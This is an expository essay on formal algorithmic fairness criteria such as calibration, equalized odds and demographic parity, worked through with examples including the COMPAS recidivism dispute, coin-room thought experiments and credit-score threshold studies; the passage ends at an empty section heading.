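# Formal Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness: Moral Philosophy, Statistics and Causal Models

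## What a fairness criterion measures, and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when an algorithm that scores people, or helps someone decide about them, treats them fairly. Banks use such algorithms to choose borrowers, and many American courts use them in deciding which defendants to release before trial. Computer scientists, statisticians, philosophers and lawyers work on the question, and many have tried to answer it with a formal criterion, a mathematical condition that an algorithm's results either meet or fail. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven criteria that compare only predictions and outcomes. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, cites surveys that list twenty or more.

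A protected trait, written A, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, where unequal treatment based on it is legally or morally suspect. In the United States, separate statutes cover employment, credit, housing and disability, according to Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The outcome, written Y, is what the algorithm is used to predict, such as whether a loan is repaid. Y = 1 is called positive and Y = 0 negative, whether or not the outcome is desirable. For a lender the positive outcome is repayment, while for a court it may be a new arrest. The base rate is the share of a group whose outcome is actually positive. A risk score is the algorithm's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a person's outcome is positive. The threshold is the score above which a person is classified as positive or a decision follows.

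### A worked example

Suppose a lender wants to test a scoring algorithm. It lends to 30 applicants, 15 green and 15 blue, regardless of their scores, and waits to see who repays. The algorithm produces only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and the lender sets the threshold at 0.5, so a score of 0.8 counts as a prediction that the applicant will repay.

| | Green, repaid | Green, defaulted | Blue, repaid | Blue, defaulted |
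|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (predicted positive) | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Score 0.2 (predicted negative) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The base rate is 60 percent for the green applicants (9 of 15) and 40 percent for the blue (6 of 15). The other measures differ in which cells are divided by which total.

| Measure | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of actual negatives wrongly predicted positive | 2/6 = 33% | 1/9 = 11% |
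| False negative rate: share of actual positives wrongly predicted negative | 1/9 = 11% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Share of predicted positives who are actually positive | 8/10 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Share of the whole group predicted positive | 10/15 = 67% | 5/15 = 33% |
| Average score of those who repaid | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Average score of those who defaulted | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Equalized odds requires false positive rates and false negative rates to be the same in every group, and this algorithm fails it badly. It meets predictive parity, which requires that of the people predicted positive, the same share are actually positive in every group. It also meets calibration within groups, which requires that in every group, a share r of the people with score r are actually positive. Among those who scored 0.8, 8 of 10 green and 4 of 5 blue applicants repaid; among those who scored 0.2, 1 of 5 green and 2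 of 10 blue applicants did. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same share of every group to be predicted positive. The algorithm fails it, since 67 percent of green and 33 percent of blue applicants are predicted positive. The last two rows of the table cover the criteria Hedden calls balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. These apply the idea behind equalized odds to scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, and the algorithm fails both.

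Most of these criteria fall into two families. Calibration and predictive parity start from the prediction and measure how often it came true. Equalized odds and the balance criteria start from what people did and measure how the algorithm had rated them. Demographic parity belongs to neither family because it ignores outcomes, which is also the standard complaint against it. An algorithm that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 9 green applicants and 6 blue ones, and so would violate demographic parity.

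Many real scores are ranks, such as 1 to 10, and aren't meant as probabilities. Fleisher therefore prefers a weaker form of calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of a positive outcome whatever their group, but doesn't require that chance to equal the score. Hedden states every criterion in terms of expected percentages, because luck affects the actual counts. In the table, for example, one more mistaken approval among the blue defaulters would double their false positive rate.

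### What COMPAS is, and what ProPublica found

Most of the field's arguments still refer back to the case of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, which was later renamed equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire about such things as earlier arrests, work, housing, drug use and the criminal behavior of friends and family, and the software turns the information into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. The formula is secret, so even the number of inputs is in doubt. Many writers put it at 137, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those are "needs factors" that play no part in the risk score.

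The dispute began in May 2016, when the American investigative news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which charged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the analysis. Through a public records request, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release. They then matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016. They checked 400 cases and found wrong matches in just under 4 percent.

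They measured whether a defendant was arrested again within two years, not counting traffic tickets and some minor municipal offenses. To compare errors, they used 7,214 defendants and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". A positive is therefore a person with a new arrest, and a false positive is a person COMPAS rated higher risk who had no new arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
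|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

Among defendants who were not later arrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were, white defendants were much more likely to have been labeled low risk. The separate score for violent crime showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. ProPublica also ran a regression to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests together. After this adjustment, Black defendants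 were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the test predicted equally well for both groups and that the unequal errors were, in a phrase ProPublica quoted, "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. Three researchers outside the company, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also replied. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they reanalyzed 5,278 of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data by the standards psychologists use to check educational tests for bias. Those standards require a given score to go with the same outcome in each group, and the scores largely met them. Among defendants rated low, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 56 and 53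 percent of those rated medium and 75 and 73 percent of those rated high. The chance that a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Once the regression included the score, race did not significantly improve the prediction of arrest.

They also objected to ProPublica's method, and some of these objections are stronger than others. They complained that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, but their own tables show a gap with either cutoff. The false positive rates are 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants with ProPublica's cutoff, and 14 and 5 percent when only high scores count. The stricter cutoff lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them, as ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out.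 Their complaint that Northpointe had built the general recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, is fair. But it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scale that way, as to the reporters who tested it in use.

### Why both sets of figures were right

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on nearly all the numbers but divided them differently. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They were 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, which is ProPublica's figure, and 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk, which is the share Northpointe considered. For white defendants, the 349 mistaken ratings come to 23 percent by ProPublica's division and 41 percent by Northpointe's, so by Northpointe's measure a higher-risk label was wrong slightly more often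 for white defendants. ProPublica's figure is the false positive rate, which Hedden defines as a share of actual negatives, here the defendants with no new arrest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly describes that rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, which would reverse ProPublica's finding.

The regressions differ in the same way. ProPublica compared the scores of people with the same later record, while Flores and colleagues compared the later records of people with the same score.

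Each division gives a rate that somebody has reason to want. A judge who sees a score wants to know how often people with that score are arrested again. A defendant who is going to stay out of trouble wants to know the chance of being labeled higher risk anyway. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found that a given score went with similar rates of reoffending in both groups. At a score of 7, for example, 61 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants reoffended. They also explained why the rate that matters to the defendant differs between the groups. If each label goes with about the same arrest rate in both groups, and the overall arrest rate is higher among Black defendants, then a larger share of Black defendants must be labeled higher risk, including a larger share of those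 who are never arrested again. The lending table has the same structure. Several research groups proved in 2016 that unequal base rates force a conflict of this kind for any imperfect score.

Both sides, though, used arrest as the measure of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, because they patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily or are biased in deciding whom to arrest. If so, the base rates of 51 and 39 percent partly reflect police behavior, as do the error rates and calibration figures that depend on them.

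### Causal models

None of these figures shows how the difference in scores came about. Researchers state such explanations exactly with a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows and equations showing which variables produce which. A simple model links race (A), the number of prior arrests (X) and the risk score (R) in the graph A → X → R. Prior arrests are here a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. With invented numbers, the equations might be X = 1 + 2A + U and R = 0.1 + 0.1X, where A is 1 for Black and 0 for white defendants, and U stands for everything else that affects arrests, averages zero and is unrelated to race. White defendants then average a score of 0.2 and Black defendants 0.4, although race does not appear in the formula for the score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a similar account of COMPAS, in which Black defendants more often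 have prior arrests and prior arrests predict reoffending.

Other models produce the same gap. If a designer had written race directly into the formula, as R = 0.2 + 0.2A, the averages would again be 0.2 and 0.4. One could distinguish these two models with data on prior arrests, since among people with equal records the gap would disappear under the chain A → X → R but remain if the formula used race directly. The same data could not distinguish the chain from a graph with no arrow from race to arrests, in which some earlier circumstance influences both (such as the family and neighborhood a person is born into). An arrow from race to arrests may also stand for more offending or for closer policing, which few people would judge the same way. So one cannot tell from a correlation between race and a score what caused it, and one needs to know the cause to call it unfair. *Statistical and Structural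 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a milder case, in which an algorithm's results correlate with gender only because gender correlates with education, which is relevant to the task. Some criteria include a causal model in their definition. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that, according to a stated model, a person's prediction would be the same if their protected trait had been different.

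### Predictions and decisions

A COMPAS score is a prediction, and jailing someone is a separate decision. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, splits an algorithmic decision system into two functions along these lines. A predictive model takes a person's features and returns a probability. A decision function takes that probability, possibly the features as well, and a measure of how good or bad each result would be, and returns an action, such as granting a loan. Only a prediction can be accurate, and only a decision has an expected benefit. Beigang thinks moral terms divide in the same way. Predictive fairness concerns whether the scores contain systematic errors about some group. Allocative fairness concerns whether the benefits and burdens handed out with the help of the scores meet the standard of distributive justice.

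Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that courts might replace money bail with electronic monitoring. The scores and the false positive rates of 45 and 23 percent would not change, but the defendants counted in those rates would wait for trial at home. Anyone who thinks this would remove most of the unfairness was objecting to an allocation rather than to the scores.

Not everyone accepts the division. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, also separate prediction from decision, but hold that fairness concerns only the consequences of decisions for people's lives. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, hold that predictive models are subject to their own standards of justice, in addition to those that govern decisions. COMPAS involves both prediction and decision. Its ten scores are predictions, but ProPublica took its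 cut between low and medium from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which reports that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores. A threshold chosen for that reason is partly a matter of decision.

### Necessary conditions and evidence

Failing a criterion proves an algorithm unfair only if the criterion is a necessary condition for fairness. If equal false positive rates are necessary, then the gap in Broward County proves COMPAS unfair. Fleisher observes that people who audit algorithms usually reason this way. Engineers who build a criterion into an algorithm's training tend to assume instead that meeting it is sufficient for fairness. It is hard to believe that demographic parity, at least, is sufficient. The lender in the example could approve the ten green applicants with the best scores and ten blue applicants drawn by lot. The shares approved would match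 exactly, but reliable blue borrowers would lose out to unreliable ones.

On a more modest reading, violating a criterion is evidence of unfairness. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, says that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives does not make an algorithm unfair but gives reason to suspect that it is. Hedden argues that none of the eleven statistical criteria is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration, but allows that violating the others may still be some evidence of bias. Fleisher treats a violation of any of the criteria as evidence, and holds that its strength depends on what one knows about the case. An auditor who traced unequal false positive rates to stale or missing records for one group would have more reason to suspect unfairness. If the cause were a difference in base rates, the auditor would next have to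 ask what produced that difference and whether the recorded outcomes could be trusted.

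## The view that a score must mean the same for every group

Calibration within groups requires a score to be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Formally, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every group a and every score r that occurs in it, where R is the score, A is the group and Y is the outcome being predicted. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 60 percent chance of a new arrest for white defendants and an 80 percent chance for Black defendants. A judge could not interpret the score without knowing the defendant's race, and a judge who applied one threshold to everybody would be holding the two groups to different levels of risk. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that calibration, alone among the eleven criteria, may be necessary for fairness, because a miscalibrated score seems to treat people differently on the basis of their group.

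The argument is so common that *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) names it the Same Meaning picture before arguing against it. Pleiss and colleagues, whom Hu quotes, gave a version based on incentives, warning that scores miscalibrated by race would encourage judges to take race into account when reading them.

Hedden suggests that fairness may require only the weaker form of calibration, because whether the rate equals the score is a matter of accuracy. But if only 20 percent of people who score 0.8 reoffend in every group, the score makes them all look far more dangerous than they are. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, call this arguably unfair too.

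### People, coins and rooms

Hedden uses a thought experiment to arrive at calibration by elimination. Each person in a population randomly receives a biased coin and a place in room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true probability of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm reads the label, uses the number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well, and the algorithm does not use the room assignment.

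Room A has 12 people with coins of bias 0.75 and 8 with coins of bias 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins of bias 0.6 and 10 with coins of bias 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Then 9 of the 12 coins and 1 of the 8 land heads in room A, and 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 land heads in room B, so both rooms have a base rate of 10 in 20.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
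|---|---|---|
| Average score of those who got heads | (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125)/10 = 0.6875 | (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52 |
| Average score of those who got tails | (3 × 0.75 + 7 × 0.125)/10 = 0.3125 | (4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4)/10 = 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 7/8 | 6/10 |
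| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

Each row shows one of the ten other criteria, and the algorithm violates all of them. It satisfies calibration, since 75 percent of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the percentages match the other three scores as well. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes in room A only because the coins there have chances of heads further from 0.5, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

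A single case that is fair but violates a condition shows that the condition is not necessary for fairness. Hedden claims to have one such case for ten criteria at once. If the algorithm in it is perfectly fair, as it appears to be, then violating these criteria does not make an algorithm even slightly unfair. The groups in his case have equal base rates, which matters because many researchers had blamed unequal base rates for the conflicts among the criteria. One might object that nobody has anything at stake in a guess about a coin. Hedden answers that one could attach payoffs to the predictions, and still nobody would be treated differently because of their room.

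The example does less for calibration itself. Surviving one counterexample does not make a criterion necessary, which is why the conclusion carries a "perhaps".

### From coins to people

Hedden concedes that rooms are a poor model of race. The people in room A have no history of oppression. Their room has no influence on which coin they hold, so the coin's label cannot be a proxy for the room, and everyone can agree that the label is the right thing to look at. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar spreads of risk than these two rooms. These differences don't invalidate the counterexample, but they limit what it can show about Broward County.

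In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point to a further difference. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A court cannot release a defendant a thousand times, so the developers of COMPAS had to estimate each defendant's risk from the records of other people. They argue that this difference matters morally because there is a duty to treat people as individuals, though other duties can outweigh it. They imagine a car insurer that could set a premium using the customer's own driving record, or could charge more because other people of the same age and sex have had accidents. The second method makes customers pay for what others did, so it needs a justification.

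The justification is usually the overall benefit of better predictions. They suggest that it may succeed only if mistakes harm different groups proportionately, and equalized odds might be what makes the harm proportionate. A criterion that is unnecessary for coins could then still be necessary for people. Similarly, they argue, if one kind of whale can be healthy while red, another kind might still have to be blue to be healthy.

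The logical point is sound, but it establishes only a possibility, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion would be necessary. Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which real people with any features are scored by any perfectly calibrated algorithm and sent to two rooms at random. Error rates may again differ between the rooms. The algorithm may well have learned from other people's records, but if that wrongs anyone, it wrongs people in both rooms alike. A defender of equalized odds would do better to say that differences in error rates matter only between groups that shape people's lives, such as races and sexes, and not between randomly filled rooms.

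### Calibrated scores that ignore useful information

Calibration gives weak protection even when a score satisfies it. Stewart and colleagues describe a group of three Asian and three Hispanic people. Two of the Asian people and one of the Hispanic people have the trait being predicted. A score of 2/3 for every Asian person and 1/3 for every Hispanic person is perfectly calibrated, although it is based only on race.

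Something similar can happen with a formula that never uses group membership. Suppose 20 green and 20 blue people apply for loans, and 9 in each group would repay. The lender's algorithm uses only credit files, and no blue applicant has one.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, good credit file | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Green, bad credit file | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Blue, no file, paid rent on time | 10 | 8 | 0.45 |
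| Blue, no file, paid rent late | 10 | 1 | 0.45 |

These scores are calibrated in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves ten green applicants and no blue ones, and so turns away all nine blue applicants who would have repaid. The lender never asked for rent records, which would have sorted the blue applicants just as well as credit files sort the green ones. An audit for calibration would not detect the omission, because 0.45 is the correct average for the blue applicants. A lender who wanted to exclude blue applicants could even leave out such data on purpose and still pass the audit. The false negative rates do reveal the problem, since they are 1 in 9 for green applicants and 9 in 9 for blue.

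Hedden can accept all this, having allowed that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva denies that calibration is even necessary for fairness and proposes another criterion, base rate tracking. It requires the difference between any two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates: E(G) − E(H) = μ(G) − μ(H), where E is the average score and μ the base rate of group G or H. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) bases the criterion on the intuition that any difference in treatment must be justified by a corresponding difference in people's traits or behavior.

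The equation requires the average scores of two groups to differ by exactly as much as their base rates do. Groups with similar base rates must therefore get similar average scores. And if women reoffend much less often than men, it would be unfair to predict similar rates for both. Eva leaves open whether to measure these gaps as differences or ratios.

Full calibration guarantees base rate tracking. If, in every group, a share r of the people with each score r turn out positive, then each group's average score equals its base rate. Both coin rooms average 0.5, for instance, so the coins are not a counterexample to Eva's criterion. But a score can track base rates without being calibrated. If we add 1/6 to all six scores in the example of the Asian and Hispanic groups, the averages still differ by 1/3, as the base rates do, but the scores are no longer calibrated. Stewart and colleagues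 also prove that base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a different weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that avoids this conflict.

Eva's 2022 article on the criterion, which Hu discusses at length, gives an example of scores that are fair but not calibrated. In the example, an algorithm predicts drivers' risk from their credit scores alone, and the four groups are the same size.

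| Drivers | Actual rate | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Among drivers who score 5 percent, the old are safer than the young, so the score overstates their risk relative to that of the young. Among those who score 10 percent, the old are more dangerous, so the score understates their relative risk. These differences cancel out overall, and both age groups have an average score of 7.5 percent and an actual rate of 3.75 percent. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to young and old.

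Hu doubts this, because an old driver with good credit gets little consolation from leniency shown to old drivers with bad credit. Among young drivers, credit has no connection with risk, yet bad credit doubles their scores. These are good objections to relying on group averages. Base rate tracking wouldn't help the blue loan applicants either, since both groups of applicants average 0.45.

### One person, many groups

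Hu's case against calibration itself starts from the fact that nobody belongs to only one group. Suppose that eight equally large groups of people all receive a score of 8 out of 10, and that the outcome occurs among them at these rates:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, age 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, age 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since the rate is 80 percent for both Black and white people. It is also calibrated by age and for each combination of race and age. But it is not calibrated by sex, since the rate is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance is 80 percent based on her race or her age, 67.5 percent based on her sex, and 70 percent based on all three. Philosophers of probability call the choice among such figures the reference class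 problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. So calibration by race alone does not show that Emily's score of 8 means the same as anyone else's.

Checking more groups cannot show that an imperfect score means the same for every group, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. For any imperfect score, one can define a group that contains only people it got wrong, such as everyone who scored 0.8 and turned out negative. The rate of positive outcomes in that group is zero instead of 0.8.

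Hu adds that defenders of the Same Meaning picture could know that calibration by race gives everyone's score the same meaning only if they knew that race is the right reference class for every person scored. But if they had a general method for finding the right class, they could look up each person's probability directly and would not need calibration.

Defenders of this view might retreat to a claim about averages, that a score of 8 means the same for women as a group as for men as a group. Hu replies that this is little comfort to the individuals concerned. Or they might say, with Hedden, that miscalibration by race treats people differently because of their race. Hu replies that a statistical criterion cannot show why a particular person got a wrong score, because an algorithm usually combines many features and doesn't first sort people by race. The coin example hides this difficulty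 because the people in it have no features except a room and a coin, and the coin's label gives the true probability, while defendants have no such label.

This defeats the claim that calibrated scores mean the same for each individual, but miscalibration by race is still a reason for concern, whatever Emily's true probability may be. If a score is miscalibrated by race, then race carries information about the outcome that the score leaves out, and a single threshold corresponds to different average risks for different races. Hu leaves room for calibration as a diagnostic tool.

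### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, a partial remedy from computer science, requires scores to be calibrated in each of a collection of overlapping groups, including combinations such as young Black women. Emily's table shows why correcting for one trait at a time is not enough. Lowering the women's scores to 6.75 and raising the men's to 9.25 calibrates the scores by sex. But among people who now score 9.25, the rate is 90 percent for Black men and 95 percent for white men, so the scores are no longer calibrated by race. Further corrections for race and then for age make the scores match the rates in all eight groups, and Emily's score becomes 7. In the lending example, adding a group for people who pay their rent on time would reveal the fault, because 80 percent of them repay with a score of 0.45.

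Multicalibration therefore addresses much of the practical worry. It protects groups defined by combinations of traits, which calibration by race or sex alone can miss, and 70 percent is a better-informed estimate for Emily than 80. But somebody has to choose the groups, and can define them only by recorded features. As more groups are added, many will be too small to give reliable rates. And if Emily also has a disability, it is again unclear which reference class is right for her. Hu grants that multicalibration may make predictions more accurate, but holds that scores would share a meaning only if the groups included the right class for every person.

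### Uses for which calibration may be unnecessary

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether calibration is required may also depend on what people do with the scores. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination. Unless the motive is hostile, such discrimination requires a type of act that leaves members of a socially important group worse off than others.

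Their first case is a service that tells viewers how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth 1 to a viewer who likes it and −1 to a viewer who doesn't, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of liking a film is p, the expected value of watching is 2p − 1, so a viewer should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a viewer who knows p for each film gains 1/4 per film on average. Suppose women get correct scores and men do not. A man who is given a score of 0.7 when his real chance is 0.4 will watch and lose 0.2 on average. Men end up worse off, and the miscalibration is unfair, unless every wrong score happens to fall on the same side of 0.5 as the real chance. Equal error rates would not prevent this, because men's mistaken choices might be films they had a 10 percent chance of liking, at an average loss of 0.8, while women's might be films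 they had a 40 percent chance of liking, at an average loss of 0.2.

In the second case, a judge decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. Different thresholds for men and women give both groups the same error rates, but because their base rates differ, the labels cannot be equally reliable for both. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner the judge keeps in prison who would not have reoffended. They find no discrimination, because the average harm among prisoners who would not reoffend is the same for men and women. But this result depends on averaging over those prisoners only. Suppose 50 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly holds 20 percent of those prisoners in each group. Averaged over all prisoners, the harm is then 0.10 per man and 0.16 per woman.

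Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, uses hiring as an example. Of 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job, 180 men but only 20 women are qualified, because past sexism kept women from getting experience. A committee that ignores sex judges 90 percent of the qualified and 90 percent of the unqualified applicants correctly. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84 percent) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27 percent) are. An approved man is therefore much more likely to be qualified than an approved woman. Yet researchers who tested the committee with identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that most of us would agree with them. If the committee gave every man five extra points, the men it approved might still be more likely to be qualified than the women. By the standard of calibration, men could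 then complain of bias against them even though they had received the extra points.

The philosopher Robert Long defended calibration by arguing that unequal false positive rates give nobody a reason to wish they belonged to another group, since the algorithm would have made the same prediction about them in that group. Lippert-Rasmussen uses the same reasoning against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10 percent chance of mistaken approval, and he would have had the same chance if he were a woman. There is also no clear reason to judge courts by a different standard from employers, or computers by a different standard from committees. Lippert-Rasmussen tentatively concludes that miscalibration is unfair only when a difference in base rates does not fully explain it.

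The judge's labels and the committee's verdicts, however, are yes-or-no predictions, so the criterion they violate is predictive parity. Hedden also rejects that criterion, based on the coin example, where a prediction of heads is right 75 percent of the time in one room and 60 percent in the other. Loi and Heitz reply that the label is what determines a prisoner's fate. That is true, but it does not settle whether the underlying scores must be calibrated.

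The real disagreement is over how to turn the committee's verdict into a probability. Of the 260 applicants it approves, 180 are qualified, or 69 percent. Giving them all a score of 0.69 would ignore sex, but the score would be badly miscalibrated for each sex. Calibrated scores would be 0.84 for the men and 0.27 for the women, and would use sex openly. With a threshold of 0.5, they would exclude all 18 qualified women whom the committee had approved. Hedden notices the same conflict in a version of the coin example without labels, where every coin in room A has a bias of 0.1 and every coin in room B a bias of 0.3. He would rather let the algorithm use the room than give up calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that calibrating the committee's verdicts would itself mean treating applicants according to their sex.

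## The view that errors must fall equally on every group

A borrower who would have repaid a loan but was refused one gains little from learning that the lender's scores were calibrated. They have more reason to ask how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, and whether this happens more often in one group than in another. Comparing these rates can reveal faults that calibration misses, as it did for the lender that had no credit files for blue applicants. Equalized odds requires error rates to be equal across groups, which means that P(predicted positive | Y = y, A = a) must be the same for every group a, both when y = 1 and when y = 0.

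In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, and the criterion becomes easier to satisfy as predictions improve. The paper also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, for cases where the positive outcome is desirable. In lending, equal opportunity requires lenders to approve the same share of the people who would repay in every group, but it sets no requirement for those who would default.

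### Adjusting an existing score

Hardt and colleagues change how the lender uses the algorithm's scores without changing the trained algorithm itself. The lender needs past data on scores, outcomes and groups to work out the new rule, but then needs only each applicant's score and group to apply it.

For each group, the lender calculates two rates at every possible threshold, the true positive rate (the share of borrowers who would repay that it approves) and the false positive rate (the share of borrowers who would default that it approves). Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve for each group. Lowering the threshold moves the group up its curve, because the lender approves more borrowers of both kinds. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match across groups, so one threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, and the groups'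 curves may meet only at their ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

The lender can solve this problem by randomizing between two thresholds with a weighted coin. The group's average rates then lie on the straight line between the two corresponding points on its curve. This makes some points achievable for every group, and the lender picks the one where errors cost least.

The method can be tried on the lender with 30 applicants, whose algorithm gives only the scores 0.8 and 0.2. Approving everyone who scored 0.8 produced false positive rates of 33 percent for green applicants and 11 percent for blue, and false negative rates of 11 and 33 percent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this is the best rule that satisfies equalized odds:

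| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval with a score of 0.8 | 9/11 | 1 |
| Chance of approval with a score of 0.2 | 0 | 2/11 |
| False positive rate | 9/11 × 2/6 = 27% | 1/9 + 2/11 × 8/9 = 27% |
| False negative rate | 1 − 9/11 × 8/9 = 27% | 2/6 × 9/11 = 27% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 64% |

The lender still makes 15 loans on average, but expects about four defaults instead of three. It has also given up predictive parity, since approved blue applicants now repay less often than approved green ones. Two green applicants with the same score of 0.8 may get different decisions. Small, Sokol and colleagues object in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that such randomization conflicts with treating similar individuals alike.

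### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by whether the borrower was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers at a given score don't default, so approving a defaulter costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a reliable borrower. They then calculated the highest profit the lender could make under each of five rules.

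| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group gets its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Share of non-defaulters who qualify, and share of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all borrowers who qualify | 69.8% |

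Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under the race-blind rule. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted best for white borrowers, and the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one that was hardest to classify.

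Hardt and colleagues regard the lost profit as a useful incentive. A lender that only maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to learn to judge a small group. Under their criteria, it loses profit until it predicts better, and unlike the borrowers, it can pay for better data. But the criteria can also hurt borrowers. In their study, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every group. In the example above, the share of reliable green borrowers turned away rises from 11 to 27 percent.

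### Moral arguments for comparing errors

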